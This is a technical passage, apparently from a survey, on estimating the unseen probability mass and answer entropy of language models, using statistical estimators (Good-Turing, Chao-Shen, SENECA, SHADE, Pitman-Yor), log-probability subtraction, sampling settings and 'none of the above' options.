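Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the exact effect of considering only answers that appeared. An answer with credence p that appears at least once in n samples has an average frequency of

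p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For A this is practically 0.40, so almost no correction is needed. For a rare answer with a credence of 0.01, it is 0.067, nearly seven times too high. The excess therefore comes mostly from the rare answers, but the Chao-Shen step reduces all frequencies by the same percentage. The total comes out roughly right, but A falls from 0.44 to 0.36, below its true credence, and D is left at 0.05, five times its true credence.

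Good and Turing's method also offers a finer correction, which estimates the combined probability of all answers that occur exactly r times as (r + 1)/n times the number of answers that occur r + 1 times. For the three singletons, this gives 2/16 combined, or about 0.04 each. For C, which occurs twice, it gives zero, because no answer in the sample occurs three times. With 16 samples, the repeat counts are too sparse for this correction, so uniform scaling is more usable.

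### The hybrid estimator

McCabe and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on five real language models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared estimates from 10 answers with a reference from 100 answers, the same comparison that showed plug-in entropy to be too low. One of the four question sets contained questions with many correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven.

Their "hybrid" estimator first estimates the number of answer classes in two ways and takes the larger value. One estimate is the Good-Turing count above. For the other, a second language model estimates how likely each reply is to imply each other reply. These likelihoods link the replies in a network, and a calculation on the network gives a soft count of its clusters. Three groups of replies with no links between them give a count of three, while partial links give fractional values. When all replies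 are different, the Good-Turing count would require dividing by zero, so the hybrid uses the soft count alone.

The entropy step is the same as Chao and Shen's, with d divided by the estimated number of classes in place of the coverage. The mean squared errors for three of the twenty combinations of model and question set were:

| Model and questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
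| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B, HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, BioASQ | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all twenty combinations. For Llama on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the typical error (after taking square roots) fell from 0.82 to 0.67, which is a real improvement but still a large error.

Part of the improvement over Chao-Shen may come from a softer grouping of answers, so it is not clear evidence of a better estimate of the unseen mass. The soft count uses only the replies in the sample and contains no information about missing ones. It exceeds the number of classes when the judging model rates replies in one class as only loosely similar.

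The hybrid also uses a share of classes where the entropy formula needs a share of probability. In the 28-answer example, a perfect count would scale down the frequencies of the six observed answers to a total of 6/28, or 0.21, although those answers really hold 0.78 of the probability. The entropy estimate would be 1.72, slightly worse than the 1.79 from Good-Turing's much less accurate count.

Coverage corrections can also overshoot when a very rare answer happens to turn up early. McCabe and colleagues found three such questions for Gemma-3-12B, where the estimate was about ten times the reference value. For example, suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.995 and another 0.005, and the second appears once in 10 samples. The true entropy is 0.03, but the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the Chao-Shen estimate is 0.53.

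### SENECA's self-consistent estimate

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the unseen mass without using the number of singletons directly. They start from the formula for the average unseen mass, the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all answers, and fill in the unknown credences as follows:

- Each sampled answer gets its frequency f times (1 − m), where m is the unseen mass.
- The unseen answers, u of them, share m equally, so each gets m/u.

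They then look for the value of m at which the formula returns m itself:

m = [sum over sampled answers of (1 − m)f × (1 − (1 − m)f)ⁿ] + m × (1 − m/u)ⁿ

For the 16 continuations with two unseen answers, the solution is m = 0.13. The sampled answers then contribute 0.088 and the unseen ones 0.044, which add up to 0.13. The equation treats the sample's unseen mass as if it were the average over all samples. McCabe and Huang justify this by noting that large deviations from the average are rare.

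The number of unseen answers has to come from a separate estimate, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed number of unseen answers | Where the number comes from | Solution for m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Good-Turing count | 0.12 |
| 2 | Chosen for illustration | 0.13 |
| 4.5 | Chao1 | 0.18 |
| 22 | True value | 0.39 |

The true unseen mass is 0.22, so using the correct number of unseen answers gives the worst estimate. The equation assigns D, E and F several times their true credence of 0.01, so it overestimates how much probability a typical sample would miss among answers like these. This is only one sample, and McCabe and Huang report that their main results, which concern entropy, changed little when they estimated the number of classes by other methods.

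Their simulations give a better idea of how the method performs on average. They drew 10 samples at a time from eight families of artificial distributions with between 2 and 50 classes. The table gives the range of typical errors in the unseen mass over the eight families:

| Estimator | No more classes than samples | More classes than samples |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
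| SENECA | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Lee-Böhme | 0.18 to 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.24 |

SENECA clearly improves on Good-Turing when there are more classes than samples. With fewer classes than samples, an estimator by Amichai Painsky is the better choice. It uses both N₁ and N₂ and is designed to keep the worst-case error small. Its errors in this case ranged from 0.13 to 0.17 and were 4% to 8% lower than SENECA's in all eight families. It also did better on the most uneven distribution with more classes than samples, with an error of 0.16 against SENECA's 0.17. A researcher who doesn't know the number of possible answers can't tell which case applies.

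SENECA's entropy estimates improved more. With more classes than samples, its typical error for equally likely classes was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Chao-Shen and 1.39 for plug-in entropy. For the most uneven distribution, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.56 for SENECA and 0.57 for Chao-Shen. Like Good-Turing, SENECA gives an unseen mass of zero when all the sampled answers are the same.

### Less bias and more scatter

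The Lee-Böhme row in the table comes from an estimator designed to have as little bias as possible. It adds further repeat counts to Good-Turing with alternating signs:

N₁/n − N₂/C(n, 2) + N₃/C(n, 3) − …

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. In the running example, the extra terms are tiny, and the estimate moves from 0.188 to 0.179. But if all 16 answers are the same, only the last term remains, and the estimate is −1. This happens 61% of the time for the forced answers in the bits problem, which have credences of 0.97 and 0.03. The average estimate is then about 0.6 too low, because the guarantee of small bias is weak when one answer dominates.

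Lee and Böhme consider this estimator too variable to use directly. They instead use a program to search many combinations of repeat counts for the one with the lowest estimated error on the given sample. The resulting estimators had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, or a typical error about 10% smaller. They did better than Good-Turing in over 96% of runs when there were at least as many samples as classes.

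Vipulanandan and colleagues accept some bias instead and move the Good-Turing estimate towards 0.5 when singletons make it unreliable. In their oil example, this raised the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204, where the assumed true value was 0.21. With their settings, the method could raise the running example's estimate from 0.188 to at most 0.194, which would remove little of an error that is typically about 0.13.

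### SHADE

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in SHADE, which estimates the number of answer classes and then the entropy. SHADE estimates the unseen mass as a weighted sum of N₁ and N₂. At 16 samples, each singleton adds 0.044, compared with 0.0625 under Good-Turing, and each answer that occurs twice adds 0.037. The estimated unseen mass for the running example is 0.17.

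SHADE converts this into a class count in the same way as Good-Turing and combines it with a soft count from a network of replies. When the estimated coverage is high, it averages the two, weighting the first more heavily, and when coverage is low, it uses a smooth version of the larger count. It then adds (d − 1)/(2n), which has the form of the Miller-Madow correction for entropy but here adjusts a class count.

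Pan and colleagues compared the counts with the number of classes in 100 replies. The table shows the average absolute error:

| Replies | Classes in the sample | Good-Turing count | Hybrid count | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.14 |

SHADE did best at every sample size, but at 10 replies its lead over the hybrid count was very small. The 100-reply reference can miss classes too. In the 28-answer example, it would contain only about 19 of the answers on average.

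### Pitman-Yor prediction

A Bayesian method starts with an explicit assumption about how probability is spread over the answers. The Pitman-Yor process is a common choice when the number of possible answers is unknown. It has two parameters, θ and σ, where σ is at least 0 and below 1. After n samples with d different answers, the chance that the next answer is new is

(θ + σd) / (θ + n)

An answer that has occurred c times has probability (c − σ)/(θ + n) of being next, and all the probabilities add up to one.

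With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the estimated probability of a new answer after the 16 continuations is 4/17, or 0.24. The estimates for A and D are 0.38 and 0.03, both closer to the true 0.40 and 0.01 than the Chao-Shen values of 0.36 and 0.05. Subtracting the same σ from every count takes proportionally more from rare answers, whose frequencies most need correction.

The parameters describe the assumed distribution. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, explain that a small θ puts most of the probability on the first few answers, while a larger θ spreads it more evenly. A larger σ gives a heavier tail, with more probability on very rare answers. Whatever the parameters, the process assumes infinitely many possible answers, which is wrong for the 28-answer example and for any multiple-choice question. The effect of the parameters on a sample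 of 16 is large:

| Method | Running example | All 16 the same | All 16 different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitman-Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pitman-Yor, θ = 5, σ = 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Pitman-Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Good-Turing | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike Good-Turing, the process never gives exactly 0 or 1 in the two extreme cases. But when σ is 0, the estimate depends only on θ and the sample size. When σ is positive, it also depends on the number of different answers, but not on how often each occurred, so a sample with no singletons could get the same estimate as the running example.

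Researchers can estimate the parameters from the sample instead of choosing them by hand, but the result then depends on singletons again. Setting θ to 0 and σ to the proportion of distinct sampled answers that are singletons, here 3/6, gives exactly the Good-Turing estimate of 3/16. Hashino and Tsukuda choose the parameters by minimising a bound on the mismatch between the model and the true distribution. They say they want to correct the bias of the entropy estimate, not to find the process that generated the data.

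### What detection tests measure

Most tests of these methods on language models check whether high uncertainty scores go with wrong answers, rather than whether the estimates of the unseen mass are accurate. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every estimate of the unseen mass would not change it.

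The results show that detection depends little on accurate estimates. In SHADE's tests with 10 replies, plug-in entropy had an average AUROC of 0.705 and SHADE had 0.694, although SHADE's class counts were more accurate. McCabe and Huang compared methods over five models and six sets of questions. The AUROCs of SENECA, Chao-Shen and three other entropy estimators differed by at most about 0.00055, even though their errors differed widely in the simulations. The soft count of clusters, which does not estimate unseen answers, had the highest AUROC. McCabe and Huang acknowledge that this task does not strictly test entropy estimation.

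A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, or many different correct answers to an open question. In both cases, even an accurate estimate of the unseen mass would be a poor guide to correctness. A direct test of the estimate would compute it from a small sample, draw many fresh answers from the same model and question, and count how many belong to classes the small sample missed. The detection tests above did not make that comparison, and SENECA's errors for the unseen mass were measured on artificial distributions.

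## Reading the unseen share from the model's own probabilities

A researcher who can read a language model's output probabilities can calculate the probability of any given string, whereas an ecologist who traps a beetle learns that the species exists but not what share of the forest's insects belong to it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it, times the probability that the string ends there.

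With these numbers, the researcher can find the unseen probability by subtraction:

unseen probability = 1 − (sum of p(s) over the distinct strings s in the sample)

Each string counts once, however often the model produced it. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda propose this calculation in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*. If every string is its own answer class, the result is the exact unseen mass M_k of the sample.

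In the bits problem, the forced-answer credences were 0.97 for "20" and 0.03 for "19". If all sixteen sampled answers are "20", Good-Turing estimates the unseen share as zero, but subtracting 0.97 from 1 gives 0.03, and one forced answer is enough to find this. If one of the sixteen is "19", Good-Turing gives 0.06, while subtraction gives the correct value, zero. Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only estimators that use nothing but the sample.

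Subtraction also works with any list of strings, regardless of how the researcher obtained it. For example, Good-Turing can't be applied to ten answers that the model listed in one reply, but the researcher can look up the probability of each as a forced answer and add up those probabilities.

### Where a string ends

Kunitomo-Jacquin and co-authors illustrate the calculation with the question of where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. The model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then either stops, with probability 0.6, or adds "city", with probability 0.4, and always stops after "city". The string "vatican" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If these are the only two strings in the sample, the unseen share is 1 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.20.

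Software that scores strings sometimes omits the factor of 0.6 because it leaves out the end-of-sequence token, which models use to end a reply. The score of "vatican" is then 0.8, which is the probability that the answer *starts* with "vatican" and so includes "vatican city".

Many researchers also normalise for length, because longer strings have lower probabilities. They replace the product of the token probabilities with its geometric mean, which is a reasonable way to compare strings of different lengths but is not a probability. Both habits break the subtraction:

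| Scoring rule | "vatican" | "vatican city" | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability, with the ending | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Ending left out | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Ending left out, normalised for length | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.37 |

Some scores that look like probabilities cannot be subtracted either. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) forces answers partway through the reasoning and scores each by the probability of its least probable token. An answer of five tokens with probability 0.9 each scores 0.9, although the whole answer has probability 0.59.

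A forced answer often ends without an end-of-sequence token. If the prompt opens a box for the answer, the closing bracket marks the end. In free text, the model may follow "20" with a full stop, a line break or the word "bits", and the probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all these continuations. The characters where the answer joins the preceding text may also form different tokens depending on what follows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues describe this problem in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), where their training method inserts a known answer after sampled reasoning. They avoid it by cutting the text just before the last character of the tag that introduces the answer.

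Tokenization causes a smaller error. A model can produce the same string from different tokens, for example "the" as one token or as "t" followed by "he". Software normally scores only the standard split, the one the model saw in training. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the probabilities of all strings can then add up to less than one, so subtraction counts the other splits as unseen.

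*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that summing a string's probability exactly over every way of splitting it into tokens is computationally intractable in general, but finds that the standard split has nearly all the probability in most cases. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues found that ignoring the other splits usually changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%, and by more for text with long, complex words. For a string with probability 0.48, a 0.5% change in the log-likelihood moves the probability by about 0.002, which matters only when the unseen mass is itself very small.

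### A test on trivia questions

Kunitomo-Jacquin and co-authors tested whether the unseen probability could warn of wrong answers. They asked falcon-40b-instruct 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. One prompt asked for the briefest possible answer and another for a single complete sentence. A second model judged whether a separate, low-temperature answer was correct, and the measure was again the AUROC.

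The unseen probability did about as well as predictive entropy, a standard score based on the average log-probability of the sampled strings. Its AUROC also held up with a single sample, while the entropy scores depended on the number of samples. Leaving out the ending and normalising for length made the unseen probability the worst score at every sample size, and it got much worse as the sample grew. The table above suggests that this happens because every additional string adds a score that is too high, so the total soon has little to do with probability.

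The single-sample result is less surprising than it looks. With one sampled string s, the unseen probability is 1 − p(s), so ranking questions by it is the same as ranking them in reverse order by p(s), the model's ordinary confidence in that answer. This doesn't require any concept of unseen answers.

The experiment covers one set of questions and one model from 2023. Like the detection tests of entropy estimators, it measures whether the score helps to find errors, not whether 0.20 is the right value for the unseen share. For strings, the value is right by arithmetic as long as the scoring is correct. It remains unknown how well the value describes answers, since each answer can have many wordings. Kunitomo-Jacquin and co-authors also acknowledge that the score ignores uncertainty between observed answers. If a model gives probability one half to each of two answers, the unseen probability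 is zero once both have appeared.

### From strings to answers

Grouping strings that give the same answer cannot raise the unseen probability, so the unseen probability of strings is an upper bound on that of answers. The two differ by the probability of unseen wordings of answers that did appear.

Suppose a model gives these credences to five strings:

| String | Credence |
|---|---|
| "1/2" | 0.70 |
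| "0.5" | 0.12 |
| "one half" | 0.05 |
| "50%" | 0.03 |
| "1/3" | 0.10 |

If the sample contains only "1/2", subtraction gives an unseen share of 0.30, but the only missing answer is one third, which has probability 0.10. The researcher can tighten the bound by looking up the probabilities of other ways to write one half and subtracting those too. Doing this for "0.5" and "one half" lowers the bound to 0.13. It remains an upper bound as long as every added string means the same as an answer in the sample.

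Grouping also makes the result less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a patient assessment in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an equivalent prompt 0.20 and 0.40. If the sample contains only "urgent review", the unseen probability of strings is 0.55 under the first prompt and 0.80 under the second, but the unseen probability of answers is 0.40 under both.

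Adding up the probabilities of different wordings is practical for numbers and names but not for sentences, where counting answer classes works much better. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.012. Sixteen different sentences like this add up to 0.18, which leaves 0.82 unseen even if every sentence the model could write means the same thing.

A researcher can also combine the two approaches. If 16 forced answers contain three singletons, the Good-Turing estimate is 0.19. If the probabilities of the sampled strings add up to 0.88, the unseen mass cannot be above 0.12, so the researcher should lower the estimate to 0.12 or less.

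### Searching for answers the sample missed

A researcher who can score any string can also search for probable answers that the sample missed, usually with beam search. This method keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial strings, extends each by one token, and again keeps the most probable ones.

For short answers, the search can also show how much probability is left to find. The probability of a partial string is the total probability of everything that begins with it, so the researcher knows exactly how much each abandoned branch contains. In the Vatican example, suppose the search finds "rome" with probability 0.12 and "italy" with 0.05. Only 0.03 is left, so no missing answer can have a credence above 0.03, compared with the limit of roughly 0.17 from 16 samples.

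When answers are sentences, beam search tends to find many wordings of the same answer. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho steer the model away from meanings it has already produced. As the model writes, a second, smaller model estimates how far the partial sentence and each earlier reply imply one another. The sampler lowers the probability of next tokens that would bring the new reply too close in meaning to an earlier one. On four sets of questions, this found more distinct meanings than ordinary sampling with the same number of replies.

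Steering changes how often the model gives each reply. To correct for this, Park and Cho weight each reply by p/q, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. A reply that the original model gives 2% of the time and the steered model gives 20% of the time gets a weight of 0.1.

The weights can make estimates very noisy. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.50 originally and 0.05 after steering, so its weight is 10. There is a 44% chance that it never appears in 16 steered replies, in which case its estimated credence is zero. If it appears once, the average weighted count is 10/16, or 0.63. Park and Cho reduce the noise with a statistical correction based on the replies' known log-probabilities.

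They also divide each weight by the sum of the weights, so that the sampled answers' probabilities add up to one. This is convenient for computing entropy, but it gives unseen answers zero probability, as sample frequencies do. For estimating the unseen share, the steered sampler is more useful for finding strings. The researcher can then add up those strings' original probabilities without weights.

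### Forced answers and continuations

Subtraction suits forced answers because they are short and follow directly from a known text. It also takes little compute. *STEP* (2026), which works with fixed lists of candidate answers, appends a short prompt at each reasoning step and reads the probabilities of all the candidates in one pass through the model. Open-ended answers of several tokens need about one pass per string. A trace of 144 sentences with six candidate strings therefore needs about 864 short passes, while sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes 14,400 long ones.

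Continuations are harder because the model can reach the same answer through different reasoning. Write z for one possible way of completing the reasoning from step k. The continuation credence is then

p_k(a) = sum over all z of p(z) × p(a | z)

where both probabilities are also conditional on the question and the reasoning so far. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of an answer in this form, with z standing for the whole reasoning trace.

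There are too many possible z to add up their probabilities, and the few in a sample account for almost none of the total. A continuation of 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Subtracting the probabilities of 16 such continuations from 1 therefore leaves almost exactly 1, whatever the answers are.

The formula does suggest a partial remedy. The sum is the average of p(a | z) over randomly chosen reasoning, so the researcher can estimate it from n sampled continuations z₁ to zₙ:

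estimated p_k(a) = [p(a | z₁) + p(a | z₂) + … + p(a | zₙ)] / n

This means stopping each continuation where the reasoning ends and looking up the probability of answer a, instead of letting the model pick one answer and counting it. For an answer named in advance, the estimate is right on average. It can also give positive credence to an answer that no continuation produced, if some of the reasoning left that answer possible.

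Averaging probabilities gives less scatter than counting answers, or at worst the same. Zhou, Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their training method, which rewards a model according to the probability of the correct answer after its reasoning. Their proof concerns the estimates used to update the model and assumes that exactly one string is correct, but the same argument works for credences. Counting has two sources of randomness, the choice of reasoning and the choice of an answer after that reasoning. Averaging removes the second:

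variance of one counted answer = variance of p(a | z) + average of p(a | z) × (1 − p(a | z))

How much this helps depends on how far the reasoning settles the answer. Suppose answer A has a continuation credence of 0.40, for which the standard error from counting 16 answers is 0.122:

| Credence in A once the reasoning is complete | Share of variance removed | Standard error with averaging |
|---|---|---|
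| 0.40 every time | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 20% | 0.110 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.4% | 0.122 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for mathematics, where the reasoning usually ends by stating the result. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) goes further and treats the answer as fully determined by the reasoning, so every p(a | z) is 0 or 1 and averaging gives the same result as counting.

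The subtraction also fails when the probabilities are averaged over continuations. Suppose the researcher lists the answers of 16 continuations, averages each answer's probability over the same 16, and subtracts the total from one. Each continuation gives nearly all its probability to its own answer, which is on the list, so the result is close to zero. In the example with 28 possible answers, the true unseen mass is 0.22. The method misses it because the missing answers need reasoning that none of the 16 continuations contains.

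Holding back one continuation at a time fixes this. The researcher lists the answers from the other 15, adds up the probabilities the held-back continuation gives them, and subtracts the sum from one. Averaging the 16 results gives a smoother version of the Good-Turing estimate. This estimate still counts unlisted wordings of listed answers as unseen. When the reasoning fully determines the answer, it reduces to the ordinary count of singletons.

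### How settings change the quantity

All of these calculations require choosing which probabilities to use, because researchers rarely sample from a model's raw probabilities. *Temperature* raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so values of T below one shift probability towards the more probable tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

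Suppose a forced answer is a single token and the model has seven options, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04 and three times 0.01. The sample contains the first two, A and B:

| Setting | A | B | C | D | Other three | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.459 | 0.256 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.285 |
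| Temperature 0.5 | 0.836 | 0.145 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.645 | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Top-k 2 | 0.706 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same two answers seen, the unseen share ranges from 0 to 0.285, and each value is correct for its setting. The raw figure describes the model's credences, while the others describe what a particular sampler would produce next.

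Counts can only estimate the second kind of quantity. With top-p 0.9 and a large sample, A, B and C will all have appeared many times, and the Good-Turing estimate will be zero. Subtracting their raw probabilities from 1 leaves 0.07. Both numbers are correct, but a researcher who confuses the two quantities could mistake the difference for an error in one of the methods. The trivia experiment used top-k 50 and top-p 0.9 at a temperature of 1, and the paper does not specify whether the token probabilities come from before or after this truncation.

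Truncation can remove more probability from longer answers. Top-p 0.9 removes up to 10% of the probability at each token, so over five tokens it removes up to 41%. In a continuation, truncation also excludes some of the reasoning the model could have produced, which can raise or lower the credence in any particular answer.

Commercial interfaces impose a different limit by reporting only some token probabilities. *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's Java library, describes a log-probability for each token of the reply and for the 20 most likely tokens at that position. The log-probabilities of the reply's own tokens are enough to score strings that the model wrote, but a string that it didn't write may need a token outside the top 20. Dixon calls such a string "unknown, not impossible", because the researcher cannot look up that token's probability.

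The list still gives some information about the tokens it leaves out. Suppose the 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.94 and the least probable has 0.002. The other tokens then share 0.06, and none can have more than 0.002, so there must be at least 30 of them. If the researcher rescales the 20 listed probabilities to sum to one, the results no longer show this 0.06.

A more basic obstacle is access to the reasoning. According to its reference, OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities for the assistant's messages and an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens. A researcher can't cut encrypted reasoning after a chosen sentence and force an answer there, so the methods in this section are mainly practical for models with public weights.

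### What semantic entropy leaves out

Some common uncertainty scores use the model's probabilities but then throw the unseen share away. *Semantic entropy* measures how spread out a model's answers are after grouping replies with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to find answers that are arbitrary and wrong. McCabe and colleagues give the version that weights replies by their probability:

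estimated credence in a class = total probability of the sampled replies in that class / total probability of all sampled replies

Dividing by the observed total makes the class probabilities add up to one. Suppose the sampled replies fall into two classes with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.85, gives 0.94 and 0.06, which have an entropy of 0.22. If the missing 0.15 is spread evenly over 15 other answers, the true entropy is 1.02.

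A model that gave the same two classes probabilities of only 0.016 and 0.001 would also get an entropy of 0.22, because the ratio between them is the same. The sampled replies account for 85% of the probability in the earlier case and under 2% in this one. With sentence-length replies, much of that difference may come from unseen wordings of the same two answers, but we can't tell from the entropy score alone.

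The formula also gives wrong estimates if the sums include every reply instead of every distinct string, because it then counts each answer's probability twice, once through its frequency and once through its weight. Suppose two answers, each with a single wording, have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and appear six and four times in ten replies. Six times 0.6 is 3.6 and four times 0.4 is 1.6, so the estimated credences become 0.69 and 0.31.

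Dividing by a small total also magnifies errors. Suppose the listed answers have a total probability of at least m, and the errors in their individual probabilities add up to e, where e is smaller than m. Dixon proves that the errors in the normalised credences then add up to at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, the limit is 0.075 when the listed answers have 80% of the probability and 0.30 when they have 20%. Dixon therefore reports the total beside the normalised credences and, when the total is low, recommends adding more answers to the list or rejecting the measurement.

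## Giving the model or the measurement an "other" option

Instead of finding the unlisted probability by subtraction, a researcher can give it a place on the list. Three different devices go by the name "other" or "none of the above":

- The model sees a list of answers ending in "none of the above" and picks one. The researcher records how probable that last choice is.
- The model writes a probability beside each answer, including one for "some answer not listed".
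- The model sees no list. A program called a parser compares each output with the listed answers and puts whatever it cannot match into a leftover category.

The leftover category counts what the model writes, whereas a "none of the above" choice or a stated probability records the model's judgement about whether the list contains the correct answer. In the earlier example, the model has credences of 0.40 in A, 0.25 in B, 0.10 in C and 0.01 in each of 25 rare answers. If the list is A, B and C and every output is readable, the leftover category will average 0.25. That average is consistent with the same model choosing "none of the above" with probability 0.05, because A looks right next to B and C, or with probability 0.60, because a quick check rules out all three.

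Showing the model the list also changes what is being measured. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models with and without answer options on 15 sets of questions. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. In the bits problem, a model whose reasoning has just supported 20 might read 19 on the list and then work out that the leading digit needs only three bits. Its probability for "none of the above" then reflects its credences after reading the list, rather than its credences p_k at step k.

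### How models use "none of the above"

Most experiments replace the correct answer with "none of the above", which makes that the right choice. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 28 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Scores fell by 30% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V3's score went from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, scores hardly changed.

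*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on 68 medical questions that a clinician had checked. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 93% to 84% accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%.

Newer models still underuse the "none of the above" option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) offered it on selection problems, some of which had no solution. It reports that no model chose the option when a solution existed. When there was none, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3%.

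How often models choose an "other" option depends heavily on the wrong answers listed with it. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three decision models (including GPT-6 Luna Decisions), which return a probability for each option instead of text. It removed every correct choice from the lists and added "none of the above". The models selected this option in 93% to 100% of cases when the wrong choices were random. When the lists kept each question's own wrong choices, they selected it in 79% to 88% of cases on the general-knowledge set HotpotQA and only 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a set of human-rights cases.

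This matters for measuring unseen answers because the listed answers usually come from the model itself. They are wrong answers that the model is likely to give, so the ECtHR result is probably a better guide than the one with random choices. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), for example, adds "None of the above" to the model's own sampled answers and treats a high probability for that option as a sign that all the sampled answers are inadequate. If that probability is always too low, it is a poor estimate of the unseen mass, though it can still rank questions by risk.

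Models underuse the option in some tests but not in others. In *DialToM* (2026), which asks models to predict how a dialogue continues, models chose "none of the above" 53% to 99% of the time when it was right. Mistral Nemo chose it only 4% to 11% of the time when it was wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that on MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.2% of questions correctly when "none of the above" was right, because it preferred well-known names.

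A model can also give the option probability for reasons unrelated to the question. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time and other models 30%, although it was right in 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question. With the question visible, DeepSeek R1 70B chose the option more selectively. It chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where that was the right answer, and 85% of its "none of the above" answers were correct.

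Wording and training also affect how often a model chooses the "other" option. On questions where no listed answer was right, Tam and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.13 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when the option read "Answer not found" and 0.32 when it read "None of the above". Training a similar model on such questions raised its accuracy from 0.29 to 0.58 where the option was right, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.55 where the option was wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model choosing the option more often in general. A researcher comparing two models, or two versions of one model, could mistake a difference in how readily they choose the option for a difference in unseen mass.

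### Stated probabilities for unlisted answers

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list all the answers they could think of and give them probabilities that sum to one. For open questions, the list had to include "None of the above". The study measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was correct. Removing "None of the above" raised the error from 0.331 to 0.501 for the small model Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. Without the option, the models had to divide all the probability among answers they could name, which made them too confident.

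These results concern the number beside the top answer, so the number beside "None of the above" could still be wrong. To check it, a researcher would collect all the cases where a model wrote 0.2 there and count how often the correct answer was missing from the list. Even if it was missing in exactly 20% of them, this would show how often the list lacks the correct answer, not how much probability the model gives to unlisted answers.

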